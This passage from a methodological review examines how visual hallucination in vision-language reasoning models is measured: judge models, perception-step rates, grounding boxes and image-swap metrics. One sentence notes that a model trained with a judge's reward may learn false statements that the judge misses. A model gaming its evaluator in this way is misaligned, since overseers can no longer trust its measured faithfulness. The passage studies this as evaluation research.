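They then built a training set that a model can't solve without the images. It has 2,880 questions about plots with 8 or 12 points. Half ask for a coordinate in the discovery form, and half ask which point fits the relation. The plots come in pairs as well. In one plot, the lowest point, K8, is at (−1, −1), and in its twin K8 is at (6, −1), so the same question has a different answer. Without the images, the untrained 7B model got only 133 of 46,080 responses right.

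On new plots with 20 points, training with real images raised the 7B model's discovery accuracy from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. After 30 steps of training with grey images, accuracy was 38.5%, and three more pairs of runs showed the same contrast. The model trained on real images got nothing right when grey images replaced the test images. Training hadn't changed its vision encoder, so the language model must have learned to use the same visual tokens better.

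The grey-image result is close to inevitable, because the grey-image model almost never answered correctly in training and so had almost no correct answers to learn from. Another version of the experiment removes this difference in training accuracy. Ye and colleagues kept the real images but gave each prompt a caption that a larger model had written without seeing the question. A model could often read the answer for a training plot from its caption. By step 30, the model trained with captions was getting 97–99% of its training questions right, about the same as the model trained without them.

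They then tested both models on the 20-point plots without captions. The model trained with captions had gained 12.0 percentage points, and the one trained without them had gained 32.3. The gap appeared in all three pairs of runs. The two models had earned nearly the same reward on the same images during training, so accuracy on the training questions did not show that one had learned much less about finding points.

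Accuracy can also rise while a visual skill gets worse. In two longer runs, Ye and colleagues trained the 3B model, including its vision encoder, on Geometry3K with real images for 400 steps. Accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% in one run and 45.3% in the other. The share of pairs in which the model found and read a named point correctly fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. A wrong coordinate is a false statement about the plot, so on that test the models hallucinated on more pairs after training than before. These runs differed from the shorter ones in several ways, including the trainable encoder and the reward, so the cause is unclear. The skill doesn't always get worse, since ordinary training with real images slightly improved it in the 7B model. Researchers have also seen medical models become more accurate as their answers became less sensitive to the image.

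By contrast, after 30 steps of training only on the plots, the 7B model was much better at finding points, but its accuracy on a broad set of ordinary visual questions had fallen from 50.9% to 41.9%. Most of the loss was on multiple-choice questions, and none of the plot questions are multiple-choice. When plots made up only a third of the training data, the model kept its accuracy on the ordinary questions (51.9%) and still made more than 80% of the gain in finding points.

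## Do the statements in the reasoning match the image?

Most studies that check a reasoning chain against the image use another vision-language model, called the judge, to do so. The resulting hallucination rate depends on how accurately the judge interprets the image, but not on whether the final answer is correct.

### Labelling each step

In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. It receives the image, the question and the chain, and follows four steps:

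1. Describe the image briefly.
2. Split the chain into sentences.
3. Label each sentence as perception or inference.
4. Label each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the image.

Unlike the judge in *MM-THEBench*, this one needs no reference steps.

These labels give the unfaithful perception rate (UPR), the share of perception steps that are unfaithful. For the chain about the two solutions, it is 1/2, or 50%. For a benchmark, Uppaal and colleagues pool the steps from all chains, so chains with many perception steps count for more. If a second chain has eight perception steps, all true, the pooled UPR is 1/10, or 10%, while the average of the two chains' rates is 25%.

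Each sentence counts once, however many claims it contains. "A red mug stands to the left of the kettle" contains three claims, and if only the colour is wrong, the whole sentence counts as unfaithful. *OmniHallu* (2026) avoids this by having GPT-4.1 split captions into single claims before checking them. On 300 samples, GPT-4.1's claims covered 92% of the claims people had listed.

Uppaal and colleagues report no correlation between accuracy and UPR, and their MMVP results are consistent with this. Of their four reasoning models, OpenVLThinker had both the highest accuracy (50.7%) and the highest UPR (11.8%), while MM-Eureka had the lowest of both (30.7% and 6.9%). Four models are too few to establish a trend, but using accuracy to rank these four by hallucination would have swapped the best and worst. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which scores reasoning chains against reference steps,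 also found accuracy and reasoning quality to be largely unrelated across 20 models.

### Per statement or per chain

Suppose that 3% of a model's statements about images are false. If errors are independent, the probability that a chain with n such statements contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

If each statement in a reasoning chain independently has a 3% chance of being false, 8.7% of 3-statement chains and 30.6% of 12-statement chains will contain at least one false statement. A model that moves from 3 statements to 12 can therefore hallucinate in its chains 3.5 times as often without becoming less reliable per statement. Even if its error rate per statement fell from 3% to 1%, the share of chains with a false statement would still rise from 8.7% to 11.4%.

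Errors are probably not independent. With 12 statements per chain and a 3% error rate, the share of chains with an error could be anywhere from 3% to 36%. It would be 36% if no chain had more than one error, and 3% if every statement in the affected chains were false. There is evidence that errors cluster. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* divided R1-OneVision's chains into segments and found about five times as much hallucination in the segments where the model was freely associating as in the rest. In Uppaal and colleagues' sample of 300 chains, the average chain had 0.6 unfaithful steps, but one had eight.

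UPR is a rate per statement, whereas h in the accuracy equation is the share of chains with at least one hallucination. A study needs to report both to show whether the model has become worse at describing images and how often its reasoning will contain something false.

### How good is the judge?

Uppaal and colleagues checked the judge against two human annotators, both co-authors, on those 300 chains. Each annotator counted the perception steps and the unfaithful steps in every chain. The researchers compared the counts using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for unfaithful ones. Without the instruction to describe the image first, its score for unfaithful steps was 0.66.

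The check is weaker than it looks because it compares only the number of sentences marked false. If the judge marks sentence 2 and a person marks sentence 3, they count as agreeing perfectly. The paper's version of the correlation also ignores constant differences, so a judge that always found one error too many would not score any lower. Agreement on unfaithful steps was only 0.56 on the ScienceQA questions, below the 0.6 that the paper treats as acceptable.

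In the same paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected unfaithful steps with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.8 out of 100. But the labels it was scored against came from Claude Sonnet 4, so the score measures agreement between two models from the same company, which may make the same mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation with human judgments of unfaithful steps was 0.66.

Some judges barely use the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Removing the image lowered their agreement with human choices by less than five points. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's agreement fell by one point, from 66.5% to 65.5%. The judges preferred the more informative answer, and their accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when that answer was the wrong choice than when it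 was the right one. Yet the same models often answered the question correctly when asked directly. These are older models, and labelling one sentence as true or false leaves less room for this bias than choosing between two answers. Still, anyone who uses a judge can run it again without the image, and if the labels hardly change, the judge isn't checking the image.

Judges also miss errors. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,997 reasoning chains, each with a single error planted by GPT-5 and verified by experts. About a third were errors of visual perception. A model got credit only if it said that there was an error and named the right type out of four. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, did so for 61.4% of the chains, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so for 55.2%. When told that every chain contained an error, Gemini still named the right type only 66.7% of the time, compared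 with 76% to 90% for human experts. Much of the difficulty was therefore in naming the type of error, which a judge that labels single sentences can partly avoid. The test included no correct chains, so it can't measure how often the models raise false alarms.

Elsewhere, false alarms were the main problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used blank or unrelated pictures to measure how often models describe an image they weren't given. Two judges put the rate at 39% and 49% in a sample where human annotators put it at 24.6%. The judges did well on blank pictures but poorly on unrelated ones, where they counted some accurate descriptions of the picture shown as inventions.

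False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose that 5% of perception steps are false, and that a judge catches 80% of those but also flags 3% of the true ones. The measured rate is

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 3% = 6.9%

and about two in five of the flagged steps are actually true. If the model improves until only 2.5% of its steps are false, the measured rate falls to 4.9%. Its errors have halved, but the measurement shows a drop of little more than a quarter.

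The judge's error rate may also vary with the model being judged. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a Gemini judge correctly assessed 87% of roughly 300 claims that experts audited. Two judges agreed less with each other on models trained with reinforcement learning than on a model trained only by imitation, probably because the remaining errors were subtler. If judges miss more of these subtle errors, they will overstate any fall in hallucination after reinforcement learning.

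A better check compares labels item by item and adds a judge from another company. *VRIQ* (2026) did both for descriptions of visual puzzles, including some by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.2 judge agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 descriptions. It agreed on 97.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, which was not shown GPT-5.2's labels, so it agreed more with another company's model than with people. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) uses a committee of five judges from four model families, trained on different samples so that their mistakes are less alike.

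### Repairing false steps

If false perception steps cause wrong answers, correcting them should raise accuracy. Uppaal and colleagues tried correcting them without retraining the model. A detector model finds the first unfaithful step in the chain. The reasoning model is told that its last sentence misdescribes the image and rewrites that sentence, up to three times, until the detector accepts it. The reasoning model then continues the chain from there, and the detector checks the new part.

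| Model | Benchmark | Detector | UPR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 8.4 → 2.1 | 35.0 → 32.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMVP | ThinkLite-VL | 8.4 → 6.5 | 35.0 → 33.3 |
| OpenVLThinker | MMVP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.8 → 2.3 | 50.7 → 47.7 |
| Ocean-R1 | MMVP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.2 → 1.4 | 41.3 → 41.7 |
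| MM-Eureka | MMVP | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.9 → 3.1 | 30.7 → 37.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | MMEvalPro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| ThinkLite-VL | HallusionBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |

ThinkLite-VL's UPR on MMVP fell by about the same amount whether Claude or the large Qwen model was the detector, but accuracy rose with one detector and fell with the other. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores would conclude that one repair had reduced hallucination and the other had increased it.

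The accuracy changes are small. MMVP has 300 questions, so ThinkLite-VL got 14 more right in one case and 9 fewer in the other, and chance could explain much of either change. Before any repair, three of the four models also scored well below the roughly 50% that guessing should get. Something other than poor vision must be lowering their scores, perhaps answers in a form that the scorer doesn't recognise.

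The HallusionBench result is better evidence that perception affects accuracy, because a nine-point gain on 1,000 questions is hard to attribute to chance. But the gain may partly come from Claude's ability to read the images. If a model writes "the dog faces left" and the only other option is "right", the detector reveals the answer by rejecting the sentence.

The Qwen detector lowered UPR on MMVP nearly as much as the Claude detector did, so the large fall does not seem to come only from one Claude model approving steps that another Claude model will later accept. The judge flagged only 1.7% of perception steps in the repaired chains, so it cannot have raised many false alarms there, but it may have missed errors. Of the 5,532 steps that the detector sent back, the models fixed 3,315 (60%) within three tries and never fixed the other 2,217.

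### Detectors and known edits

An object detector can check some claims without relying on a judge's general impression of the scene. Grounding DINO, for example, takes a phrase such as "red car" and returns boxes around matching regions, each with a confidence score. *OmniHallu* uses a version of it to check whether objects appear in the image, but uses a group of three vision-language models to check attributes and relations.

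*Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) describes an older detector-based method, Woodpecker. A language model turns each claim into a short question and a search phrase. Grounding DINO searches for the phrase and keeps up to five boxes with a confidence of at least 0.35. The language model then writes a factual sentence from the boxes, which can be compared with the original claim. If the detector finds nothing, this version skips the item. This is a problem because the detector should find nothing when the vision-language model has invented an object, though it can also miss a real object that is small, partly hidden or described in unusual words.

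A match isn't proof either. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the highest score for a single phrase reflects one local match, and doesn't show that the same visual evidence supports the claim when the search is repeated. Uppaal and colleagues tried giving their judge Grounding DINO's boxes as extra help, but dropped the idea because many of the boxes were wrong or irrelevant.

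Researchers who control what the images show don't have to rely on a judge or a detector for the truth. For *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 3,000 pairs of photographs by recolouring, moving or removing objects, so they know exactly how each pair differs. On pairs with two to five changes, GLM-4.5V detected a difference 92.5% of the time, but its reasoning scored only 58.3% for agreement with the real changes. Lv and colleagues take this to mean that nearly 42% of its reasoning steps are not fully grounded.

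Their other figures suggest a milder interpretation, because these models left out far more changes than they made up. When GLM-4.5V named a type of change, it was right 92.5% of the time, but it named only 55.9% of the changes present. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were 92.4% and 52.3%. An omission is a hallucination only if the output also includes a claim that nothing else has changed.

### Making the model point

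Another approach is to ask the model where in the image it found its answer. *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes reasoning chains in which every step gives the coordinates of a box. To find the colour of a plate, the model would box the man at the table, then the woman beside him, then the plate in her hand. Existing models couldn't do this reliably without training, so in the tests they gave only one answer and one box for each of 994 questions.

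Wu and colleagues report three scores. Answer accuracy compares the answer with the key. Box accuracy is the share of boxes whose overlap with the correct box is more than half of the area that the two cover together. Two equal squares, 10 units wide, pass if one is shifted sideways by 3 units (70/130, or 0.54) and fail if it is shifted by 4 (60/140, or 0.43). The third score is

consistency = both right / (both right + only answer right + only box right)

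If a model gets both the answer and the box right on 50 questions, only the answer right on 20, and only the box right on 10, its consistency is 50/80, or 62.5%. The formula excludes questions where both are wrong, so a model with counts of 5, 2 and 1 would also score 62.5%, however many other questions it failed.

They tested each model in two orders, with the answer before the box and with the box before the answer (all scores in %):

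| Model | Answer first: answer / box / consistency | Box first: answer / box / consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.8 / 48.5 / 47.2 | 29.0 / 68.1 / 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1 / 64.3 / 56.8 | 52.0 / 72.6 / 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8 / 39.6 / 39.0 | 9.6 / 75.4 / 9.7 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 66.5 / 43.8 / 37.8 | 56.2 / 40.4 / 32.6 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0 / 47.2 / 42.2 | 61.4 / 59.8 / 48.3 |
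| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.2 / 40.1 / 35.4 | 58.9 / 47.6 / 37.2 |

In both families, the largest model is less consistent than the second largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models are not less prone to hallucination. The table shows that answer accuracy is a poor guide to box accuracy, since the three Qwen models are within three points of each other on answers but 25 points apart on boxes. But it doesn't show that the 72B model is worse at perceiving images, because when that model gives the box first, it finds the right region more often than any other model in the table. It then answers only 9.6% of the questions correctly. It seems to be failing to follow the requested format, since it gets only 23.3% of the yes/no questions right, where guessing would get about half.

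A wrong box can also just mean that a model is bad at writing coordinates. The smallest model in the study, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, answered 64% of the questions correctly in the answer-first order but placed no boxes correctly. Training LLaVA-7B on grounded chains raised its consistency from 10.1% to 58.1% but its answer accuracy only from 70.0% to 74.5%, so a large part of what it learned was probably how to draw boxes.

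When a model zooms in as it reasons, the crop shows which region it chose to enlarge. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared these crops with boxes that experts had drawn around the decisive evidence, which on average filled less than 0.7% of the image. On 100 reasoning questions, the model Thyme was more accurate than Mini-o3 (69% against 58%), but it had the right region in only 29% of cases, against 78% for Mini-o3. Thyme zoomed in for only 7% of the questions, so it usually answered from the full image rather than from a wrong crop. The paper's definitions don't explain how it could have the right region more often than it zoomed in. Any crop that contains the evidence is scored as correct, even one that covers the whole image.

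Nasr Azadani, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VISTAQA*, ask for more precise evidence, in the form of a mask that marks the relevant pixels. General-purpose models can't draw masks, so they write a description and a segmentation model, SAM3, draws the mask from it. The joint score for each question is

√(answer score × mask score)

where neither score can go below 0.1. A correct answer with a useless mask gets √(1 × 0.1), or 0.32. Gemini 3 had the highest answer accuracy of all the systems tested (62.3%) but the lowest joint score among those using SAM3 (39.6%). GPT-5.4 with thinking had the highest joint score (45.5%). The fault may lie partly with SAM3, which the researchers themselves found often failed to pick out the right object from a text description.

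About a quarter of the 1,157 questions ask about something that isn't in the image, and the correct response is to say so and mark nothing. GPT-5.4 recognised 25.2% of these cases without thinking and 39.2% with it, so on this test reasoning made the model less likely to accept an invented object. Checking only the masks would have been misleading, because across all models 21.8% of responses marked nothing even though the written answer didn't say that the object was missing.

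Newer and larger models can do better at both answering questions and identifying the right evidence. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B answered 69.3% of questions correctly and Qwen3.6-27B answered 73.6%, but the larger model scored nearly twice as high for identifying the right evidence, at 0.654 against 0.346. In the same study, models received parts of an image over several turns, and 39.3% of their correct answers came before the necessary evidence did, so those answers can't have depended on it.

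Finding the right region doesn't make a statement about it true. If a model draws a perfect box around the kitchen clock but wrongly writes "the clock shows 2:20", it passes the region check and has still hallucinated. In a real example from Li and colleagues, Pixel-Reasoner zoomed in on the right child but described the child as sitting instead of standing. An evaluation therefore needs to check the words as well as the regions. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) checks both during training, because rewarding correct answers alone often made the reasoning worse. A judge checks the objects, attributes and relations in each reasoning chain, and a formula compares the chain's boxes with the correct ones. A model trained this way should be evaluated with a different judge, since it may have learned to write the kind of false statement that the training judge misses.

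## What happens when the image is removed or swapped?

Removing or swapping the whole image tests whether a model's answer depends on it, which a judge that only checks statements against the image can't determine. The test is easy to run on almost any benchmark because it needs no judge and no hand-drawn boxes. The results are easy to misread, though, because an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, and a changed answer doesn't prove that it used the image properly.

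### One question, three images

Suppose a benchmark includes the kitchen photograph and asks whether it is time to take the bread out. A researcher asks the question with the photograph, then with a plain grey rectangle, then with an image from another item. The scorer marks all three answers against the key for the original photograph, "not yet". If the last image shows a kitchen clock at ten to five, a model that reads it correctly will say "yes" and lose the point, which is a sign that its answer depends on the image.

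Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, built a set of measures on this test. (Their paper is not the *Beyond Accuracy* that examined zoomed crops.)

- Visual Reliance Score (VRS) is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the swapped one.
- Blank Drop (BD) is accuracy with the real image minus accuracy with the grey one.
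- Image Sensitivity (IS) is the share of items on which the model answers differently for the real and swapped images.
- The benefit rate is the share of items that the model gets right with the real image and wrong with the swapped one. The harm rate is the share where the opposite happens.
- Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate (HVRR) is the share of items on which the chain makes a visual claim and the answer is the same for both images.

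Here is an invented set of ten multiple-choice items:

| Item | Key | Real image | Grey image | Swapped image | Visual claim in the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | Yes |
| 3 | C | C | C | C | No |
| 4 | D | D | A | A | Yes |
| 5 | A | A | B | C | Yes |
| 6 | B | B | B | D | Yes |
| 7 | C | A | A | C | Yes |
| 8 | D | B | B | B | Yes |
| 9 | A | C | A | D | No |
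| 10 | B | D | D | D | No |

The model gets six of the ten items right with the real images, five with grey images and four with swapped ones, so BD is 0.10 and VRS is 0.20. Its answer differs between the real and swapped images on items 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so IS is 50%. Items 4, 5 and 6 go from right to wrong (benefit 30%), and item 7 goes from wrong to right (harm 10%). Item 9 goes from one wrong answer to another, so it counts only toward IS. On items 1, 2 and 8, the model makes a visual claim but its answer doesn't change, so HVRR is 30%.

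VRS always equals benefit minus harm, here 30% − 10%. IS equals benefit plus harm, plus any changes from one wrong answer to another. "Harm" is a strong word for what happened on item 7, because a model that guesses among four options when it sees the wrong image will be right a quarter of the time.

### Three versions of a medical model

Zafar, Murali and Vashist tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two published versions of it that another team had trained for medicine with RLVR. That team trained one on 23,000 text-only medical questions and the other on image questions from the PMC-VQA dataset. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PathVQA (microscope slides), PMC-VQA (mixed medical images), and SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both radiology).

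| Benchmark | Model | Real (%) | Grey (%) | Swapped (%) | VRS | IS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | Base | 62 | 48 | 62 | 0.00 | 42 |
| PathVQA | Text-trained | 56 | 52 | 65 | −0.09 | 46 |
| PathVQA | Image-trained | 60 | 48 | 56 | 0.04 | 32 |
| PMC-VQA | Base | 50 | 29 | 25 | 0.25 | 63 |
| PMC-VQA | Text-trained | 44 | 30 | 25 | 0.19 | 65 |
| PMC-VQA | Image-trained | 57 | 48 | 44 | 0.13 | 55 |
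| SLAKE | Base | 60 | 53 | 43 | 0.17 | 45 |
| SLAKE | Text-trained | 62 | 46 | 44 | 0.18 | 47 |
| SLAKE | Image-trained | 55 | 45 | 49 | 0.06 | 43 |
| VQA-RAD | Base | 54 | 44 | 45 | 0.09 | 43 |
| VQA-RAD | Text-trained | 63 | 51 | 49 | 0.14 | 42 |
| VQA-RAD | Image-trained | 63 | 44 | 46 | 0.17 | 29 |

On PMC-VQA, training with images raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, but it raised accuracy with the wrong image even more, from 25% (chance with four options) to 44%, so VRS fell from 0.25 to 0.13. Accuracy with a grey image also rose, from 29% to 48%. The model had trained on questions from the same collection, so it had probably learned which answers tend to be correct in that collection. The seven-point gain is therefore weak evidence of better vision.

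But the fall in VRS doesn't show that the model has become worse at reading images. Once a model can answer a question from the text, it also gets the question right with the wrong image, so the question stops adding to VRS even if the model could still have found the answer in the real image.

On VQA-RAD, the image-trained model has a higher VRS than the base model (0.17 against 0.09) but lower sensitivity (29% against 43%). Zafar, Murali and Vashist conclude that sensitivity reflects "actual visual dependence". A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both images, so its VRS is zero. To reach a VRS of 0.17 on 100 questions, the image-trained model must have changed at least 17 answers when the image changed. This conflicts with the paper's other conclusion, that VRS can improve through better text shortcuts without any use of the image.

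We can reconcile IS and VRS if every VQA-RAD question in the sample is yes/no, because every changed answer is then either a benefit or a harm. IS is benefit plus harm and VRS is benefit minus harm, so we can solve for benefit and harm. For the base model, benefit is (43 + 9) / 2 = 26% and harm is 17%. For the image-trained model, benefit is 23% and harm is 6%. Training reduced benefit by 3 percentage points and harm by 11, so the share of changes in the right direction rose from 60% to 79%. These results seem to fit a model whose answers have become less erratic better than one that has stopped using the image.

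With grey images, the text-trained model keeps 81% of its VQA-RAD accuracy (51% against 63%), and so does the untrained model (44% against 54%). The paper also calls the text-trained model's result definitive evidence of text-only solution paths. But if the questions are yes/no, 51% is about what random guessing would score, and Ye's correction for guessing reduces the 81% to (51 − 50) / (63 − 50), or 8%.

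With 100 questions per benchmark, chance could account for many of these differences. The paper gives 95% intervals only for VRS on PathVQA: −0.12 to 0.13 for the base model, −0.21 to 0.05 for the text-trained model and −0.07 to 0.16 for the image-trained model. The text-trained model scored higher with the wrong slides than with the right ones, but its interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no effect. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up, also used 100 items per benchmark. Its intervals for the difference in VRS between two models extend 0.12 to 0.15 on either side of the estimate. If similar intervals apply here, the fall of 0.12 on PMC-VQA is borderline and the rise of 0.08 on VQA-RAD could easily be due to chance.

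Pooled across the four benchmarks, the image-trained model's accuracy is 58.8%, against 56.5% for the base model. That is a difference of nine questions in 400, and the interval reported in the follow-up includes zero. The pooled fall in sensitivity, from 48.2% to 39.8%, is better supported. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives an interval of about 2 to 15 points for the fall. So this training probably made the answers change less often when the image changed, but the data are only weak evidence that it made them more accurate.

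### An unchanged answer can come with a true statement

HVRR is the measure that is supposed to detect hallucination. To decide whether a chain makes a visual claim, a program looks for words such as "shows", "left", "irregular" or "mild" in a statement that adds something not in the question. If it finds such a statement and the answer is the same for both images, the item counts as hallucinated, even though no one has compared the statement with the image.

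Suppose the question is whether a liver is normal. The model is given a scan of a healthy liver, writes "the liver has a smooth outline" and answers "yes". It answers "yes" again when the image is swapped for a scan of another healthy liver. Both answers are correct and the statement is true, but the item counts towards HVRR. If the model instead describes a lesion that isn't in the original scan, answers "no", and then answers "yes" to the swapped scan, the item doesn't count, even though the reasoning contains a hallucination.

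Even a perfect model can have a high HVRR. Suppose the true answer to a yes/no question is "yes" for 60% of the images in a benchmark, and we swap each image for another at random. The true answer is "yes" for both images with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and "no" for both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so a model that never makes a mistake repeats its answer 52% of the time. If it also describes the image accurately every time, its HVRR is 52%. If 90% of the true answers were "yes", its HVRR would be 82%.

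The three real models average 38% to 43%, which the paper presents as a high rate of hallucination. It also says that a model whose answer stays the same in more than half of its chains with visual claims is "more often ungrounded than grounded". The perfect model would be on the wrong side of that line. (The calculation assumes that the question makes sense for the other image. A perfect model asked about the liver in a picture of a foot would say that it can't tell, which would lower its HVRR.)

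HVRR also adds very little information beyond image sensitivity. In chains with a visual claim, the answer stayed the same 54.5% of the time for the base model, 53.4% for the text-trained model and 60.9% for the image-trained one. Across all chains, the figures are 51.8%, 50.0% and 60.2%. Whether a chain uses visual words barely predicts whether its answer will change, so HVRR is close to the share of unchanged answers multiplied by the share of chains with visual words.

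The number of options also affects HVRR, because two answers match by chance less often with four options than with two. This could help explain why HVRR is lowest on PMC-VQA (24% to 31%), a result the paper links to that benchmark's stronger dependence on images.

One of the paper's examples does show a hallucination. The question is whether the liver is normal, and the text-trained model answers yes for an abdominal scan. When a chest X-ray replaces the scan, the model's chain includes the caveat that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, but then describes the liver as appearing normal in size and shape. The image-trained model answers that it cannot tell. But the false statement is in the chain about the X-ray, and the program searches for visual claims in the chain about the real image, here the scan, where the description may be accurate.

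*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) replaced the image in each of 5,000 medical questions with three unrelated everyday photographs in turn. Answers that stayed exactly the same under all three were right more often than the others, by about 13 points on average within each model. Some of them were probably easy to guess from the text. Still, the result is direct evidence against treating unchanged answers as hallucinations, because discarding them would have removed the more accurate group.

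Zafar, Murali and Vashist describe a check that could have settled the matter for their own models, but they don't report the results. For each model, they describe auditing 50 wrong answers that came with visual claims, and sorting the claims into those that refer to real image content and those that contradict or ignore it.

The paper also defines HVRR in two ways. Its equation divides by all items, while its algorithm divides only by the items with a visual claim. In the toy set, these give 3/10 and 3/7. The published figures follow the equation. Someone who programs the measure from the algorithm would get about 61% for the image-trained model instead of the published 43%, and could easily conclude that the model is worse.

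### The July follow-up

In their July paper, Zafar and colleagues keep the three models and four benchmarks and add more ways to alter the image. They send no image, cut the image into squares and rearrange them, or damage it with noise, blur, compression or blocked-out patches. They also replace it with a "hard negative", the image most similar to it by CLIP's measure among those whose questions have a different answer. This is a stricter test than a random image, because a model can tell a chest X-ray from a microscope slide without interpreting either.

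They also trained a model, CORAL, from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The training reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus another 0.5 if the answer changed when the hard negative replaced the real image. Across the 400 questions, CORAL was 6.7 points more accurate than the base model (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5), and its harm rate fell from 14% to 6%. VRS rose from 0.128 to 0.165, but the increase could be due to chance.

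This paper avoids several of the March paper's weaknesses. It compares models on the same items, reports intervals for those comparisons, and identifies which effects are too small to establish. Its results also show why it's better to compare final answers than whole replies. Almost none of the base model's long replies matched word for word after the image changed, which makes the model look extremely sensitive to the image, but its final answer stayed the same 52% of the time.

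CORAL's final answer stayed the same 70% of the time, so it changed less often than the base model's, even though CORAL had been rewarded for changing its answer. Since VRS is benefit minus harm, CORAL's benefit rate must be about 22.5%, compared with 26.8% for the base model. As on VQA-RAD, harm fell more than benefit, which raised VRS and lowered sensitivity. Zafar and colleagues call the 70% a "real and unfavourable result", but it is at least partly good if most of the changes CORAL stopped making were unhelpful.

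The paper also introduces new problems. It renames the harm rate "Visual Hallucination Rate" and claims to reduce visual hallucination by 8 points, but this means only that fewer questions were answered wrongly with the real image and correctly with the altered one. No one checked the model's statements about the images. The paper redefines HVRR more sensibly, as the share of sentences whose visual claims remain when the image is removed, but it gives no values, and CORAL writes no reasoning that the measure could apply to. "Image Sensitivity" now means the share of answers that stay the same, which is the reverse of its meaning in March.

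The July paper's description of the altered images is also doubtful. It uses "shuffled" to mean that squares of the image were rearranged, whereas in March the word meant another item's image, yet the accuracies for the three older models are the same as the March averages. Such different alterations are unlikely to give identical results for all three models, so these figures probably come from the original swaps. The July paper also defines the benefit rate by comparison with no image, but the column for that rate contains plain differences in accuracy. These differences would equal the benefit rate only if no model ever got a question right without the image and wrong with it.

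The hard negatives have a subtler flaw, because the "different answer" is the answer to the other image's own question. Suppose one item asks whether the liver is enlarged (no), and a similar scan comes from an item that asks whether there is fluid around the lungs (yes). The scans qualify as a pair because the answers differ, but the liver may be normal in both. A model that correctly answers "no" to the liver question for both scans would then miss the extra reward in training.

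This flaw also makes the paper's most striking comparison hard to interpret. With 500 questions per benchmark, replacing the image with its nearest neighbour lowered the models' accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, but by 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models may well use medical images less, but the difference could also arise because two nearly identical scans share an answer more often than two similar photographs do.

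### Without an image, defaults matter

The July paper reports results with a grey image and with no image, and the gap between the models is very different in the two tests. With a grey image, the base model loses 13.0 points of accuracy and the image-trained model loses 12.5, so they would appear to depend on the image about equally. With no image, they lose 22.0 and 4.0 points, and the base model would appear to depend on the image more than five times as much.

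The accuracy gap may depend more on how a model behaves without an image than on how it uses one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with visual noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that demonstrably use X-rays said "no" whenever they answered, so their accuracy was the share of answered questions whose correct answer was "no". On a benchmark where every finding is present, the same behaviour would reduce their accuracy to zero and make them look entirely dependent on the image.

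The answer options can also help a model. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025), GPT-5 answered 37.7% of 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly from the text alone. When irrelevant options replaced the four wrong ones, it scored 20%, the same as guessing. Part of its original score apparently came from ruling out options that didn't fit.

Blank Drop therefore depends as much on the benchmark as on the model. According to *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, five commercial models gained 77 points from the image on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, but only 1 point on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM. Without images, at least one of the five models was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, whereas at least one of five independent guessers would be right on 70%.

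Asadi and colleagues found that models score worse when told to guess without an image, so *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) removed the images from its exam questions without telling the models. Two studies that differ only in whether they tell the model the image is missing could report different Blank Drops for the same model.

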